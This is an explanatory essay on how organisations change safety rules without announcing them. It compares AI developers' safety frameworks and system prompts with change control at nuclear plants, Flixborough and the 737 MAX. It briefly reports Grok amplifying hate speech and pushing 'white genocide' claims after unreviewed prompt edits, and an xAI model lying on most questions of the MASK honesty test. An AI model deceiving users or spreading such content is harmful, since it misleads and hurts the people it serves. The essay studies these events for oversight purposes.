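# Detecting Unannounced and Unnoticed Changes in AI Safety Rules and Procedures

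## What counts as a silent change

A silent change is a revision that alters what a written safety rule requires without the people who rely on the rule finding out. Such rules include operating procedures at nuclear plants, hospital protocols for giving drugs, and the policies that companies building the most capable AI models have for testing and releasing them. Organisations revise these rules mostly for good reasons, such as new equipment or lessons from an accident. But when a change is silent, an operator can follow a step that no longer applies, or an inspector can check the work against a promise that the company has withdrawn.

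Silent changes can happen in several kinds of document that AI developers keep. The most public is the safety framework, a developer's published policy on how it tests its models for severe risks (help with building biological weapons, for example) and what it does about the results. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve developers with such a policy in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, and all twelve policies include terms for updating them. Staff use the framework to decide whether a model may be released. Auditors, and increasingly regulators in the European Union and California, check the developer's conduct against it.

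A model specification is a document describing how a developer wants its models to behave. Users consult it to learn whether odd behaviour is intended or a fault. Developers also use it in training, so a model's behaviour partly depends on the specification's wording.

The dependence is more direct with a system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's message. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, reinforced hate speech in threads on the social network X. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, quoted an explanation from Grok's own account that a one-line instruction to "follow the tone and context" of the user had led the model to go along with earlier posts in the thread. Nolan (2025) reported in *Fortune* that xAI announced a rule change the same month, saying that it had "tweaked the prompts" and put the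 details on GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

Procedures are the written steps staff must follow for a task. They are the hardest of these documents for an outsider to check because companies seldom publish them. The staff who do the task may have no other guidance.

### The terms

Finding a change takes a baseline, meaning the approved version that someone sets beside a later one. Most differences between the two will be trivial. A material change is a change in what the rule requires, as opposed to its wording alone. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, a comparison of successive versions of developers' safety frameworks, counts a change as material if it alters at least one of six things:

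- the scope of the rule
- the threshold or trigger that brings it into play
- the actor responsible
- the strength of the obligation
- what the company discloses
- the consequence that follows from a result

A change in the strength of a commitment is the easiest to overlook. One developer wrote that its safety case (a structured argument that a model is safe enough) "will be updated" through adversarial testing, and later wrote that safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary". The later wording covers the same topic but no longer requires updates. Zhu considered tracking only strength but decided against it because most of the material changes in the collection involve scope, actor or consequence instead.

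Deciding whether a change is material is partly a matter of judgement. Zhu treats a list that opens with "including" as part of the rule, so removing an item is a material change, but treats a list that opens with "for example" as illustration. Another reader could classify these lists differently. California's law on frontier AI relies on the phrase "material modification" but doesn't define it.

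The revision account is the organisation's own statement of what changed. It may be a changelog, an announcement, or a redline, which is a copy of the document with every addition and deletion marked. Readers of a redline still have to work out which edits matter.

A silent change is a material change to a rule or a system that its owner does not identify to those who rely on it. The definition includes running systems because developers can change those too. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) uses a similar term for undisclosed changes to a deployed model or the filters around it. "Silent" describes the public record and implies nothing about motive. People can leave a change out of a changelog because they never thought of it as a change.

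An unnoticed change is one that the owner marked or announced but readers missed. In April 2026, Meta changed its response to a model that its tests placed at "high" risk from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations", provided that the mitigations reduce the risk to moderate or lower. The change appears in Meta's changelog in almost exactly those words. Anyone who still believes that a "high" result alone prevents Meta from releasing a model has missed an announced change.

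Silent and unnoticed changes are easy to confuse because both leave the reader relying on a rule that no longer exists, but they need different remedies. The rule's owner has to disclose more to fix silent changes, but if readers miss announced changes, more disclosure may do nothing or may make the important line harder to find.

Neither term covers drift in practice, where the text stays the same but people depart from it. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan described how engineers on the space shuttle programme found damage to the booster rockets' seals that the design did not allow for, judged it acceptable and flew again, until they were judging each flight by the damage they had already accepted. She called this the normalisation of deviance. Scott Snook, in *Friendly Fire* (2000), studied how American fighter jets shot down two American helicopters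 over northern Iraq in 1994, killing 26 people, and used "practical drift" for the slow separation of local habit from written procedure. An AI developer can depart from its text much faster. In a framework of 20 August 2025, xAI committed to deploying models only if they lied less than half the time on a particular test. xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), for a programming model, is dated 26 August, and *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, put that model's rate at 71.9%. One release is hardly a drift, but detecting either requires someone to compare the conduct with the text, since comparing two versions of the text would find nothing.

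### A limit that xAI dropped

Ten months later the text changed as well. The test is MASK (Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge). xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) describes it as 1,000 questions on whether a model reports its beliefs faithfully under pressure to lie. The tester records the model's answer in a situation that rewards lying, then asks about the same matter in a separate setting to find out what the model believes, and compares the two. The dishonesty rate is the share of questions on which the model has a consistent belief and explicitly contradicts it.

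In its framework of 30 December 2025, xAI (2025) made deployment conditional on a rate of lying of "less than 1 out of 2 on MASK", or fewer than 500 lies on the full set of 1,000 questions. The framework also required models to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on biology and chemistry.

The version that took effect on 30 June 2026 omits both numbers and does not mention MASK. xAI (2026) instead applies "systemic risk acceptance criteria" with "a margin of security" to each identified risk, and bases the final decision on "an overall judgment" of the evidence.

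Of Zhu's six dimensions, only the threshold changed. The strength of the obligation arguably stayed the same, since xAI still commits to releasing a model only if the risks are acceptable. But people outside the company can no longer check compliance by comparing a published MASK score with one half, because they have no way to measure a score against "acceptable". Zhu codes the change as a weakening because a qualitative criterion replaced a number.

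The revision may have been defensible. The limit was lax, and the LessWrong post had already objected that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment. The limit also did not constrain xAI's main models at the time. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports a rate of 0.27 for that model and 0.43 for the older Grok 4, on a modified set of the questions. The June framework also added commitments, including a full risk assessment at least once a year. Zhu finds 44 material changes in total: 24 weaken, remove or relocate a commitment, 10 strengthen one and 10 are new. But xAI published no defence of the revision, and no list of changes that readers could have asked it to justify.

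The staff who drafted the revision knew about the change, but there is no public record of whether they told their colleagues. Regulators may have received an explanation in private. Everyone else could find the change only by comparing the December text with the new one. Zhu could still get the December file from xAI, but the June document has no changelog, and nothing else in it would prompt a reader to make the comparison. xAI's *Trust & Safety* page gives "to keep the community informed" as the reason for publishing the framework, yet a member of that community who had read the December version would have gone on believing in a limit that no longer existed.

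xAI does document some changes. Its *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) opens with a changelog dated 17 August that lists a correction to the MASK results among other edits. xAI was therefore still running a version of the test after it had dropped the limit, but outsiders can no longer point to anything that a bad score triggers.

### From a change to a response

For a change to do no harm to the people who rely on a rule, six things have to happen. Each can fail separately.

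1. Someone records the change, so that the old and new texts both survive under names that tell them apart. This fails when a company swaps a file and keeps the label. By late March 2025 Meta had replaced version 1.1 of its framework with another version 1.1, in which it had cut the words "match or" from the statement of scope. Models that merely equalled the best existing ones then fell outside the framework.
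2. Someone classifies the change as material. The failure here is to file a new requirement under wording. In the same Meta file "i.e." became "e.g.", which turns a complete list into a set of examples. Zhu judged that edit not material, and a stricter reader might disagree.
3. The organisation announces it. xAI's failure was total, but a partial one is possible. Microsoft's changelog of February 2026 has a line about "adjusting the update cadence"; the company had gone from reviewing its framework every six months to every twelve, and the line gives no direction.
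4. The people who rely on the rule notice the announcement. They may never open it. Meta's changelog for its 2026 revision is on page 44.
5. They understand what the change does. Google DeepMind once defined a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research with the figure "e.g. 2x", then removed the figure while announcing that it had "sharpened" its definitions. Under that heading a reader could easily take a loosening for a clarification.
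6. They act on it. A break at this point looks like a test script that still contains the old limit, or a regulator who reads about the change and asks nothing.

Small failure rates add up over a sequence like this. If each step worked nine times in ten, independently of the others, all six would work only 53% of the time (0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53). This figure is only an illustration, since the steps are surely not independent in practice: a careless organisation tends to be careless throughout. A determined reader can also find changes without an announcement by comparing the texts directly, as Zhu did with xAI's, but this shifts the work from the organisation, which knows what it changed, to everyone else.

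### What older industries can offer

Much of the knowledge about these failures comes from high-reliability industries, which run hazardous technology every day with far fewer serious accidents than one would expect. Researchers at Berkeley developed the concept in the 1980s from studies of air traffic control, nuclear power and aircraft carriers. Chemical plants and hospitals have since adopted many of the same methods, with mixed success. High-reliability industries have dealt with the problem for decades. A crew coming on shift works from a procedure that someone else may have amended overnight, and a missed amendment can kill people. These industries have had to build routines for approving a change, telling the crew about it and learning from cases where the message did not get through. Their safety record is only indirect evidence for any one routine, because they adopted many at once.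 The sociologist Charles Perrow also argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems are too complex and too tightly coupled for any routine to make them safe.

The comparison is limited because AI safety frameworks and models can change more often than reactors do. A reactor's design can stay much the same for years. Anthropic has issued nine versions of its safety framework since September 2023, five of them between February and July 2026. Versions 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3 came out 27 days apart, so a review board that took two months over each revision would have been reviewing all three at once. Developers can also alter the models themselves without giving them a new version number.

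## How organisations control a change before it takes effect

In change control, an organisation records, classifies, reviews and approves a proposed change before putting it into effect. This is meant to stop anyone from changing a safety rule simply by editing a file. When staff find that a rule changed without their knowledge, someone has usually skipped one of these steps or done it badly.

American regulators have written the steps into law for several industries. For nuclear plants, eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments* (10 CFR 50.59) sets out which changes an operator may make alone and which need prior approval from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Appendix B to part 50 (on the same page as eCFR's *Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors*) covers quality assurance, including document control. Chemical plants come under *Process safety management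 of highly hazardous chemicals*, a standard from OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency. Makers of medical devices have had a new regulation since 2 February 2026. FDA's *Quality Management System Regulation* (2026) explains that the Food and Drug Administration rewrote its rules around an international standard, ISO 13485:2016.

### The steps

The names differ between industries, but the work divides roughly like this:

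| Step | Input | Output | Usual failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | A fault, an idea or new equipment | A proposal with the old wording, the new wording and the reason | Someone makes the change without proposing it |
| Classification | The proposal | A decision on which later steps apply | A material change gets the label "editorial" or "like-for-like" |
| Safety evaluation | The proposal and the existing safety analysis | A written judgement of what could go wrong | The evaluator assesses part of the change, or an earlier version of it |
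| Independent review | The proposal and the evaluation | Agreement or objections from someone who did not write them | The reviewer lacks the background and signs anyway |
| Approval | The reviewed proposal | A decision and an effective date | The approver lacks the authority or the facts |
| Training | The approved text | Staff who can carry out the new step | Staff receive a memo and start work |
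| Distribution and withdrawal | The approved text and a list of places that hold the old one | The new version where people work, the old one out of use | An old copy survives in a binder or a script |

OSHA requires an employer to address five matters before making any change: its technical basis, its effect on safety and health, its effect on operating procedures, how long it will last and who must authorise it. Duration matters because temporary fixes tend to stay in place after the reason for them has gone.

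Change request forms don't catch changes that nobody proposes. As a backstop, OSHA requires employers to certify each year that their operating procedures are "current and accurate", and to audit compliance with the whole standard at least every three years. A manager can sign the certificate without walking round the plant, so it is only as reliable as the check done before signing.

### How a nuclear plant sorts its changes

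A nuclear operator decides whether a proposed change needs a recorded evaluation and, separately, whether it also needs the NRC's approval in advance, according to the NRC's *Changes, Tests and Experiments* (2001), guidance for the agency's inspectors.

The first step is to decide whether a modification meets the definition of a "change". It does only if it affects a design function (what a piece of equipment has to do), the method of performing or controlling that function, or an evaluation showing that the equipment will perform it. The baseline is the plant's final safety analysis report, in which the operator describes the plant and analyses possible accidents. Procedures are covered if they contain information described in that report, such as how staff operate a pump or how quickly they are assumed to respond.

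If the edit does count as a change, the operator checks it against eight criteria. It must obtain an amendment to its licence before going ahead if the change would do any of the following:

- cause "more than a minimal increase" in the frequency of an accident that the report has analysed, or in the likelihood that equipment important to safety will malfunction
- cause more than a minimal increase in the consequences of such an accident or malfunction
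- make possible a different type of accident, or a malfunction with a different result, from any in the report
- exceed or alter a design limit for one of the barriers that hold in radioactive material
- depart from a method of evaluation that the report describes

Anything that alters the technical specifications, which are the operating limits in the licence, needs an amendment regardless.

The criterion on methods allows an operator to alter part of a method only if the results are conservative or essentially the same, and to adopt a different method only if the NRC has approved it for that purpose. xAI made roughly this kind of change when it replaced a numerical limit on lying with an overall judgement, but it did not need anyone's permission.

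When an operator makes a change on its own authority, it writes an evaluation explaining why the change needed no amendment. At least every 24 months, it sends the NRC a brief description of these changes with a summary of each evaluation. The NRC may therefore first hear of a change nearly two years after it took effect, but there is a written evaluation that someone can ask to see.

An edit leaves much less of a record if the operator decides it is not a "change". The operator has to evaluate and report an edit only if it meets the eCFR definition of a change, so this edit never appears in the report to the NRC. An inspector would have to ask about the operator's decision not to classify it as a change.

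The NRC now wants to leave more of this to operators. In July 2026 it proposed what it called its most comprehensive update to nuclear plant licensing in decades. Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* (2026) describes two amendments to section 50.59. Operators could use numerical risk estimates to show that an increase is no more than minimal. They could also change some methods without the NRC review currently required, if they had an acceptable programme for verifying and validating them. Another proposal would offer a streamlined alternative to Appendix B. The public comment period closed on 31 August. POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reports that the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, expects the commission to review a final rule around the end of 2026 or early 2027.

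A decent argument for the numbers is that an inspector can check a calculation more easily than a paragraph about what counts as minimal. But the same proposal would give the operator more freedom over the methods that produce the numbers.

### Review, training and the old copy

Under Criterion VI of Appendix B, on document control, authorised staff must review each document or change for adequacy and approve its release. The organisation must get it to the place where people do the work and ensure that they use it there. The organisations that reviewed and approved the original document must also review and approve any change, unless the plant designates another. This is sensible because the original reviewers are most likely to know why an odd-looking line is there.

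Appendix B requires only modest independence. Criterion III requires people other than the original designers to check a design, but they may work for the same organisation. Criterion I requires quality assurance staff to have enough independence from cost and schedule to raise problems. OSHA's paragraph on management of change is looser, because it leaves authorisation to the employer's own procedures and does not require a second person to review the change.

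OSHA requires everyone whose job a change affects, including contractors, to be informed and trained before the affected part of the process starts up. A memo informs them but does not train them. For initial and refresher training, the employer must also record how it verified that each employee understood. Read literally, that duty does not cover training in a change, so an employer could train its staff in a new step without keeping evidence that they understood it.

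An organisation that distributes a new version of a document also needs to withdraw the old one, because an old copy left on the workbench is a hazard. Clause 4.2.4 of ISO 13485 requires a device maker to have current versions available where people use them and to prevent the unintended use of obsolete ones. The maker must also keep at least one copy of each obsolete document for a defined period, which gives anyone who later needs to work out what changed a baseline for comparison.

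The FDA also protected its own rule from unnoticed changes by referring specifically to the 2016 edition of the standard. If the standards body issues a new edition, the FDA will assess it and, if appropriate, amend the regulation through the normal rulemaking process. A reference to the current edition would have let a private body change American law by publishing a new one. The FDA's inspectors may now also read internal audits, supplier audits and management reviews, which the previous regulation did not allow.

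Organisations sometimes fail to control documents properly even where the law requires it. The NRC's *10 CFR 50 Appendix B Notices of Nonconformance (NON) and Violation (NOV)* lists inspections that led to findings under Criterion VI. They include a 2013 inspection of a steel company in Thomasville, Georgia, and a 2015 inspection of Kinectrics, a Toronto firm whose work includes safety-related components for operating nuclear plants.

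### One edit under two labels

In an invented example, a plant's procedure reads "Test the standby pump every three months", and someone proposes changing "every three months" to "periodically".

If the person who classifies the edit labels it a material change, an evaluator looks up what the safety analysis assumes about the pump. An idle pump can fail without anyone knowing until the next test, and on average the fault will have lasted for half the interval between tests. If the pump fails at a rate λ and staff test it at intervals of T, it is out of action for about λT/2 of the time. With one failure every ten years and a test every three months, that is 0.1 × 0.25 / 2, or about 1.3%. With a yearly test it is 5%. "Periodically" does not specify T, so the evaluator cannot calculate this fraction or show that the increase in risk is minimal.

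The evaluation then goes to the group that approved the original procedure, which can refuse the edit or ask for a numerical limit. If the proposer only wanted some slack in the schedule, "every three months, and never more than four months apart" would be enough. Once the approvers have signed this version, staff tell technicians the new limit, update the maintenance software and remove the old sheet from the pump room.

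Now suppose the label is "editorial: wording brought into line with other procedures". A proofreader checks the grammar, but nobody evaluates the change or shows it to the original approvers. Nobody provides training either, because the requirements appear to be the same. The technicians carry on testing every three months out of habit. A year later, a planner who has read the current procedure has to enter a test interval in the maintenance software and chooses twelve months. The next auditor compares the test records with the word "periodically" in the procedure and finds nothing wrong.

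Appendix B would not necessarily rule out the edit either. Criterion V requires procedures to include criteria for judging whether staff have done important work satisfactorily, but allows these to be "quantitative or qualitative", so "periodically" might meet the requirement.

Classification is the weak point because a change classified too leniently skips the reviewer and approver who could catch a mistake in the safety evaluation. The decision also comes early, when people know least about the change, and the person making it may be the one who wants the change. Proposers have an incentive to choose a lenient label, because one that is too strict immediately delays them by weeks, while one that is too lenient has no consequences until something breaks.

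Organisations need to exempt some edits from the full change process. If every edit goes through it, reviewers who spend their days on trivial corrections will start to skim, and staff will learn to avoid the system. OSHA exempts "replacement in kind", which it defines as "a replacement which satisfies the design specification". This works well for a valve, since anyone can compare the new part with the specification. A sentence in a procedure has no such specification, so someone has to judge whether an edit keeps the same meaning.

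One remedy is to have someone other than the proposer choose the label, with the old and new wording side by side. Another is to recheck a random sample of editorial edits. If staff mislabel ten edits as editorial in a year and a second person rechecks one in ten of all editorial edits, the chance of catching at least one mislabelled edit is about 65% (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Sampling is a reasonable way to discover repeated mislabelling, but each mislabelled edit still has a nine in ten chance of not being rechecked.

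### Flixborough

On 1 June 1974 an explosion destroyed the Nypro chemical works at Flixborough, in the north of England, and killed 28 people. The plant made a raw material for nylon by passing hot cyclohexane, a flammable liquid, under pressure through six reactors in a row. In late March staff had found a long crack in the fifth reactor. They removed that reactor and connected the fourth to the sixth with a temporary bypass so that production could continue.

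*The Flixborough Disaster* (1975), the report of the official Court of Inquiry, found that nobody had calculated whether the bypass between the reactors could withstand the forces that the pressure would create. The openings on the reactors were 28 inches across, but the bypass was a 20-inch pipe because that was the size the plant had available. The reactors stood at different heights, so the pipe needed two bends, and it had a flexible bellows at each end. The only drawing was in chalk on the workshop floor. Staff tested the pipe before restarting the plant, but at a pressure too low to open the safety valves.

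The failure came at the classification step. Managers saw a job of reconnecting two vessels and getting back to work, and did not recognise that they were redesigning part of the plant, so evaluation and independent review never began. The post of works engineer was vacant, and the remaining senior staff were chemical engineers without the mechanical training to see the problem. A "design change" box on a form might not have helped much, because someone would still have had to know that it applied.

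Under OSHA's later definition, the bypass would not have qualified for any exemption for like-for-like work, because a bent 20-inch pipe does not satisfy a specification for 28-inch connections. Calling the bypass temporary would not have excused it either, since OSHA treats duration as another factor to consider in advance.

Some engineers have disputed the Court's account of how the pipe failed, and a rival theory is that a smaller pipe broke first. The criticism of the missing design work applies whichever pipe broke first. The Court recommended that companies design, build and test modifications to the same standard as the original plant. Criterion III of Appendix B applies much the same principle to nuclear plants.

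### The 737 MAX

Nobody evaluated the change at Flixborough. Boeing and its regulator evaluated a new system on the 737 MAX, but Boeing then changed the design, and the regulator's assessment did not reflect the changes.

The system was MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), software that lowers the aircraft's nose by moving the horizontal stabiliser on its tail. Boeing originally intended it for a rare high-speed manoeuvre. It acted only when the angle between wing and airflow was steep and the g-force was high, and it could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. During flight tests, Boeing decided that the aircraft also needed MCAS at low speeds. In March 2016, Boeing removed the g-force condition and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, about four times the original. The software relied on a single sensor to measure the angle. False readings from that sensor led MCAS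 to push the nose down repeatedly in two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, which killed 346 people.

*Timeline of Activities Leading to the Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX 8 Aircraft* (2020), a report by the inspector general of the US Department of Transportation, reconstructs what the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) knew. Boeing did not send the FAA any certification documents that detailed the change. The FAA's flight-test staff knew about it, but key certification engineers and the staff who decided how much training pilots needed told the inspector general that they did not. The Joint Authorities Technical Review (2019), a panel of regulators from several countries, found that the certification documents never presented MCAS for evaluation as one complete function.

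The main failure was therefore in the safety evaluation. The FAA had accepted an analysis of a weaker system, and nobody required Boeing to seek acceptance again when the system became stronger. Boeing had reconsidered the hazard internally and kept its rating because it assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and counter a false activation. An outside reviewer with the new figures could have challenged that assumption.

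*The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 2020) describes a 2013 Boeing meeting about how to present MCAS. The meeting notes record a concern that calling it a new function could mean more work on certification and training, and a suggestion to present it as part of the existing speed trim system. On the day in March 2016 that Boeing's managers approved the stronger version of MCAS, the company asked the FAA for permission to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The FAA agreed. Flixborough's managers seem to have misclassified their bypass out of ignorance, but the 2013 notes show that people at Boeing considered how much scrutiny a label would bring.

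### Who may change an AI safety framework

AI developers do not need a regulator's approval before a revised safety framework takes effect, although some laws now require them to publish revisions. Each company sets its own rules for approving revisions, which its framework may or may not describe.

Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (May 2025), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive who oversees the policy, propose changes, and the board of directors approves them. The board must consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but the Trust cannot veto revisions. The Trust's members have no financial stake in the company and elect some of its directors. Anthropic also committed to updating the public text before any change takes effect and to recording the differences in a changelog.

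Under version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025), an internal committee called the Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes to the framework and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone he designates, then decides, and can go against the recommendation. A committee of the board can review the decision, which stands unless the board reverses it.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has the least detail. Version 3 (September 2025) commits the company to reviewing the framework at least once a year and describes what the review should consider, such as new research and the company's record of following the framework. It does not name a person or body that must approve any resulting changes.

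These are the rules as they stood in 2025. Anthropic has since revised its policy, and a company can revise any clause of its own policy, including the one on who approves revisions. A nuclear operator cannot revise section 50.59, because it is federal law. The table compares the 2025 rules with those for an American nuclear plant, and "not public" marks what an outsider cannot know.

| Step | US nuclear plant | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
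|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request | The operator | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Not public | Not public |
| Classification | Legal definition, then eight criteria | Not public | Not public | Not public |
| Safety evaluation | Written, and open to the NRC | Not public | Not public | Yearly review; findings not public |
| Independent review | Organisations that reviewed the original, unless the plant designates another | Long-Term Benefit Trust gives its view | Safety Advisory Group, which is internal | Not public |
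| Approval | Authorised staff, plus the NRC if a change meets any criterion | Board | Chief executive or designee; board can reverse | Not public |
| Training | Appendix B requires it in general terms | Not public | Not public | Not public |
| Distribution and withdrawal | To the place of work, and in use there | Public text before the effective date; internal copies not public | Public text; internal copies not public | Public text; internal copies not public |

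The classification row may make the nuclear plant look slightly better than it should compared with Anthropic. Anthropic's clause makes no exception for small edits, so if the board approves every edit, none can skip approval by being mislabelled as minor. Outsiders cannot tell whether the board reads each edit or accepts a summary from the people who proposed it. A summary would bring back the classification problem, because its writer would decide which changes to bring to the board's attention.

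The larger gap is in the internal procedures used to carry out a framework. A developer may commit in its framework to testing for dangerous capabilities, but internal procedures determine which questions go into the test, how many attempts the model gets and what score prompts concern. Staff could change any of these without changing the framework's text. At a nuclear plant, section 50.59 covers the procedures and methods of evaluation described in the safety analysis report, as well as the equipment. AI developers publish some of their methods when they report on a model, but they do not publish the procedures themselves or say who may change them.

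More is public about system prompts, although this is mostly their text and not the process for changing them. Anthropic has published dated versions of the prompts for its Claude apps since August 2024. OpenAI publishes its model specification and its revisions, but at the end of 2025 neither OpenAI nor Google had a comparable public record of the prompts behind ChatGPT and Gemini.

xAI's prompts became public because its change control failed. On 14 May 2025 someone at the company altered Grok's system prompt in the early hours, and Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI stated that the person had got round its existing review process for prompt changes. It began publishing the prompts on GitHub and promised further checks so that employees could not change a prompt without review. Outsiders can now read an instruction like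 the one that Grok's account blamed for its hate speech that July, but they cannot tell whether a reviewer had read it and thought it harmless.

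## How two versions of a document are compared

People outside a company can seldom see how it approved a change, but they can work out what changed if they have both the old and new texts. Software finds every difference in wording, usually within a second. Deciding which of those differences alter a rule requires comparing the obligations in each version.

### Line by line

Many comparison tools look for the longest common subsequence of two texts. This is the longest series of lines that appears in both versions in the same order, even if other lines come between them. The tools treat those lines as unchanged and mark the remaining lines in the old version as deleted and the remaining lines in the new version as added. Programmers call the result a diff, after a Unix program from the 1970s.

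In an invented example, a company's release procedure has four lines: "Test the model", "Send the results to the board", "Wait for approval" and "Release the model". In the new version, "Release the model" comes second and the other three lines keep their order.

The tool fills in a grid with the old lines down the side and the new lines across the top. Cell L(i, j) holds the length of the longest common subsequence of the first i old lines and the first j new lines. If old line i and new line j are identical, then L(i, j) = L(i−1, j−1) + 1. Otherwise, L(i, j) is the larger of the values in the cells above and to the left. Cells outside the grid count as zero.

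| | Test | Release | Send | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Test** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Send** | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| **Wait** | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| **Release** | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

The 3 in the bottom right corner means that three lines keep the same order in both versions. The tool works back through the grid from that corner to identify them as "Test", "Send" and "Wait". It therefore marks "Release the model" as deleted from the end and added after the first line.

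This output is correct but easy to misread. Every line of the old procedure is still there, word for word, but the company now releases the model before the board has seen the results.

When a file holds a whole paragraph on one line, a line-by-line comparison marks the entire paragraph as changed even if only one word is new. Many tools therefore make a second pass that compares individual words. The February version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) included the risk that the assistant might pursue the wrong objective "due to misunderstanding the task". By April OpenAI had changed this to "due to misalignment, misunderstanding the task". A word-level comparison marks only "misalignment". This one-word edit adds a different cause of failure, since a model can understand a task and still have the wrong aims.

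### What defeats a line comparison

When an author moves a passage, a comparison tool shows a deletion in one place and an addition in another, perhaps thirty pages apart. Some tools look for matching blocks and label them as moves, but this works only if the wording stays nearly the same. If the author also changes "will" to "may" during the move, that change is hard to spot in two large blocks of marked text.

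Wholesale rewriting is worse because the common subsequence shrinks to a few stray lines, or to words like "the" and "model", and the tool marks almost everything as changed. A reader then has to go through both documents in full, which the tool was supposed to make unnecessary.

When a definition changes, the tool has the opposite problem and marks too little. Each rule in OpenAI's Model Spec has an authority level, which determines who can override it. Until September 2025 the top level, "Platform", had the same authority as "System". OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record that the company then renamed the top level "Root" and placed it above "System". A diff marks the new name and the lines that set out the new order, but it does not mark the other passages that mention "System", although the new order changes their effect too.

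Readers can guard against this by finding and rereading every rule that uses a term whose definition has changed. This is tedious, and they first have to notice that the edited line was a definition.

### Tracing commitments

Zhu compares the commitments in safety frameworks. A commitment is a statement in which the developer undertakes, however weakly, to do something. Its grammatical subject is the developer or one of its staff, and its verb is one like "will", "intend" or "may". "We evaluate every model before release" also counts, because the present tense in a policy describes a standing practice. Definitions, past test results, other people's duties and descriptions of risks do not count.

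The procedure has four steps:

1. List every commitment in the old version.
2. For each one, find the passage in the new version that governs the same matter, wherever it now stands and however the developer has worded it.
3. Code what happened to the commitment.
4. Read through the new version for commitments that have no counterpart in the old one.

The second step deals with moved passages and much rewriting, because the match depends on what a passage governs. The last two steps produce six possible outcomes:

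| Outcome | When it applies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Retained | The change is not material | A developer renumbers its capability levels and keeps the same obligations |
| Strengthened | The duty becomes stricter or wider | A yearly review becomes six-monthly (invented) |
| Weakened | The duty becomes looser or narrower | A developer replaces three named councils with an "appropriate governance function" |
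| Removed | The new version has no counterpart | Anthropic drops a commitment to delete a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model |
| Relocated | The commitment survives only in a companion document or among non-binding recommendations | Anthropic's commitments on security audits move to its separate compliance framework |
| Added | The old version has no counterpart | xAI commits to a full risk assessment at least once a year |

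To judge strength, one of the six dimensions that can make a change material, Zhu uses a ladder with four rungs:

1. "must", "will", "commit to", or a practice stated in the present tense
2. "intend to", "aim to", "expect to"
3. "may", "could", "consider"
4. "recommend", "encourage"

The developer that changed "will" to "may" in its commitment to update safety cases went down two rungs.

A list that opens with "including" counts as part of the rule because every item it names is certain to be covered, even though the list is not exhaustive. Zhu cites *Reading Law* (2012), a guide to legal interpretation by the judge Antonin Scalia and the lexicographer Bryan Garner, in support of this. The codebook treats items introduced by "for example", "e.g." or "such as" as mere illustrations.

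Some revisions weaken a commitment in one respect and strengthen it in another. When Meta replaced "Do not release" with "Deploy with mitigations", it also began to require strong additional evidence that the mitigations would withstand attack. Zhu codes these cases as weakened and flags them as mixed. This coding somewhat inflates the number of weakenings, since 54 of the 306 material changes to existing commitments are flagged as mixed. The flags are public, so anyone can recount without those cases.

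Coders can miss changed definitions because the codebook excludes sentences that define terms. A coder will catch a redefinition only by applying the new definition to each commitment that uses the term. Thresholds are an exception in practice, since the coding sheet has a row for at least one threshold that is worded as a definition.

### The threshold that lost its number

That row concerns when Google DeepMind considers a model to be speeding up AI research. In version 2.0 of the company's framework (February 2025), a model reached this level if it "can or has been used" to accelerate AI development, with progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates". In version 3.0 (September 2025), a model reached it if it "has been used" in this way and progress is "substantially accelerating from historical rates".

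A word-level comparison easily finds all of these changes, marking "can or" and "(e.g. 2x)" as deleted and showing "historical" in place of "2020-2024". A commitment-level comparison pairs the two sentences because both set the first level for the same capability. The dimension that changed is the threshold, and Zhu codes the change as a weakening because the threshold no longer includes a number.

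This reasoning conflicts with the codebook, which treats anything after "e.g." as illustrative, so deleting "2x" alone should arguably not count as material. The change of baseline is a stronger reason to call the edit material. Two people who disagree about whether AI progress has accelerated can both measure it against 2020–2024, but "historical rates" could refer to any period. Suppose progress ran at 1 unit a year in 2020–2024, then at 2 units, and now runs at 3. That is three times the fixed baseline but only 1.5 times the more recent rate. Averaging over several slower decades would instead show the model crossing the threshold sooner. The new wording is clearly vaguer, but whether it is looser depends on which period the company chooses.

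Removing "can or" may matter more than removing the number. Under the old wording, a model that was able to accelerate research this much could reach the threshold before anyone had used it to do so. Read literally, the new wording applies only once the acceleration has happened, which is awkward for a threshold meant to give warning.

### Fifteen marks, five changes

Anthropic published a redline of its policy's revision from version 3.0 (February 2026) to version 3.1 (April). Zhu traced this revision to find out how much sorting readers of a redline still have to do.

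The redline has 15 marked passages. Six are editorial: the version number, the date, two single-word insertions, the changelog entry and a sentence that permits something without requiring it. The other nine make five material changes, of which four weaken a commitment and one adds a new commitment. The remaining 56 commitments are unchanged. The redline shows every material change, but a reader has to set aside the six editorial passages and work out that the other nine amount to five changes.

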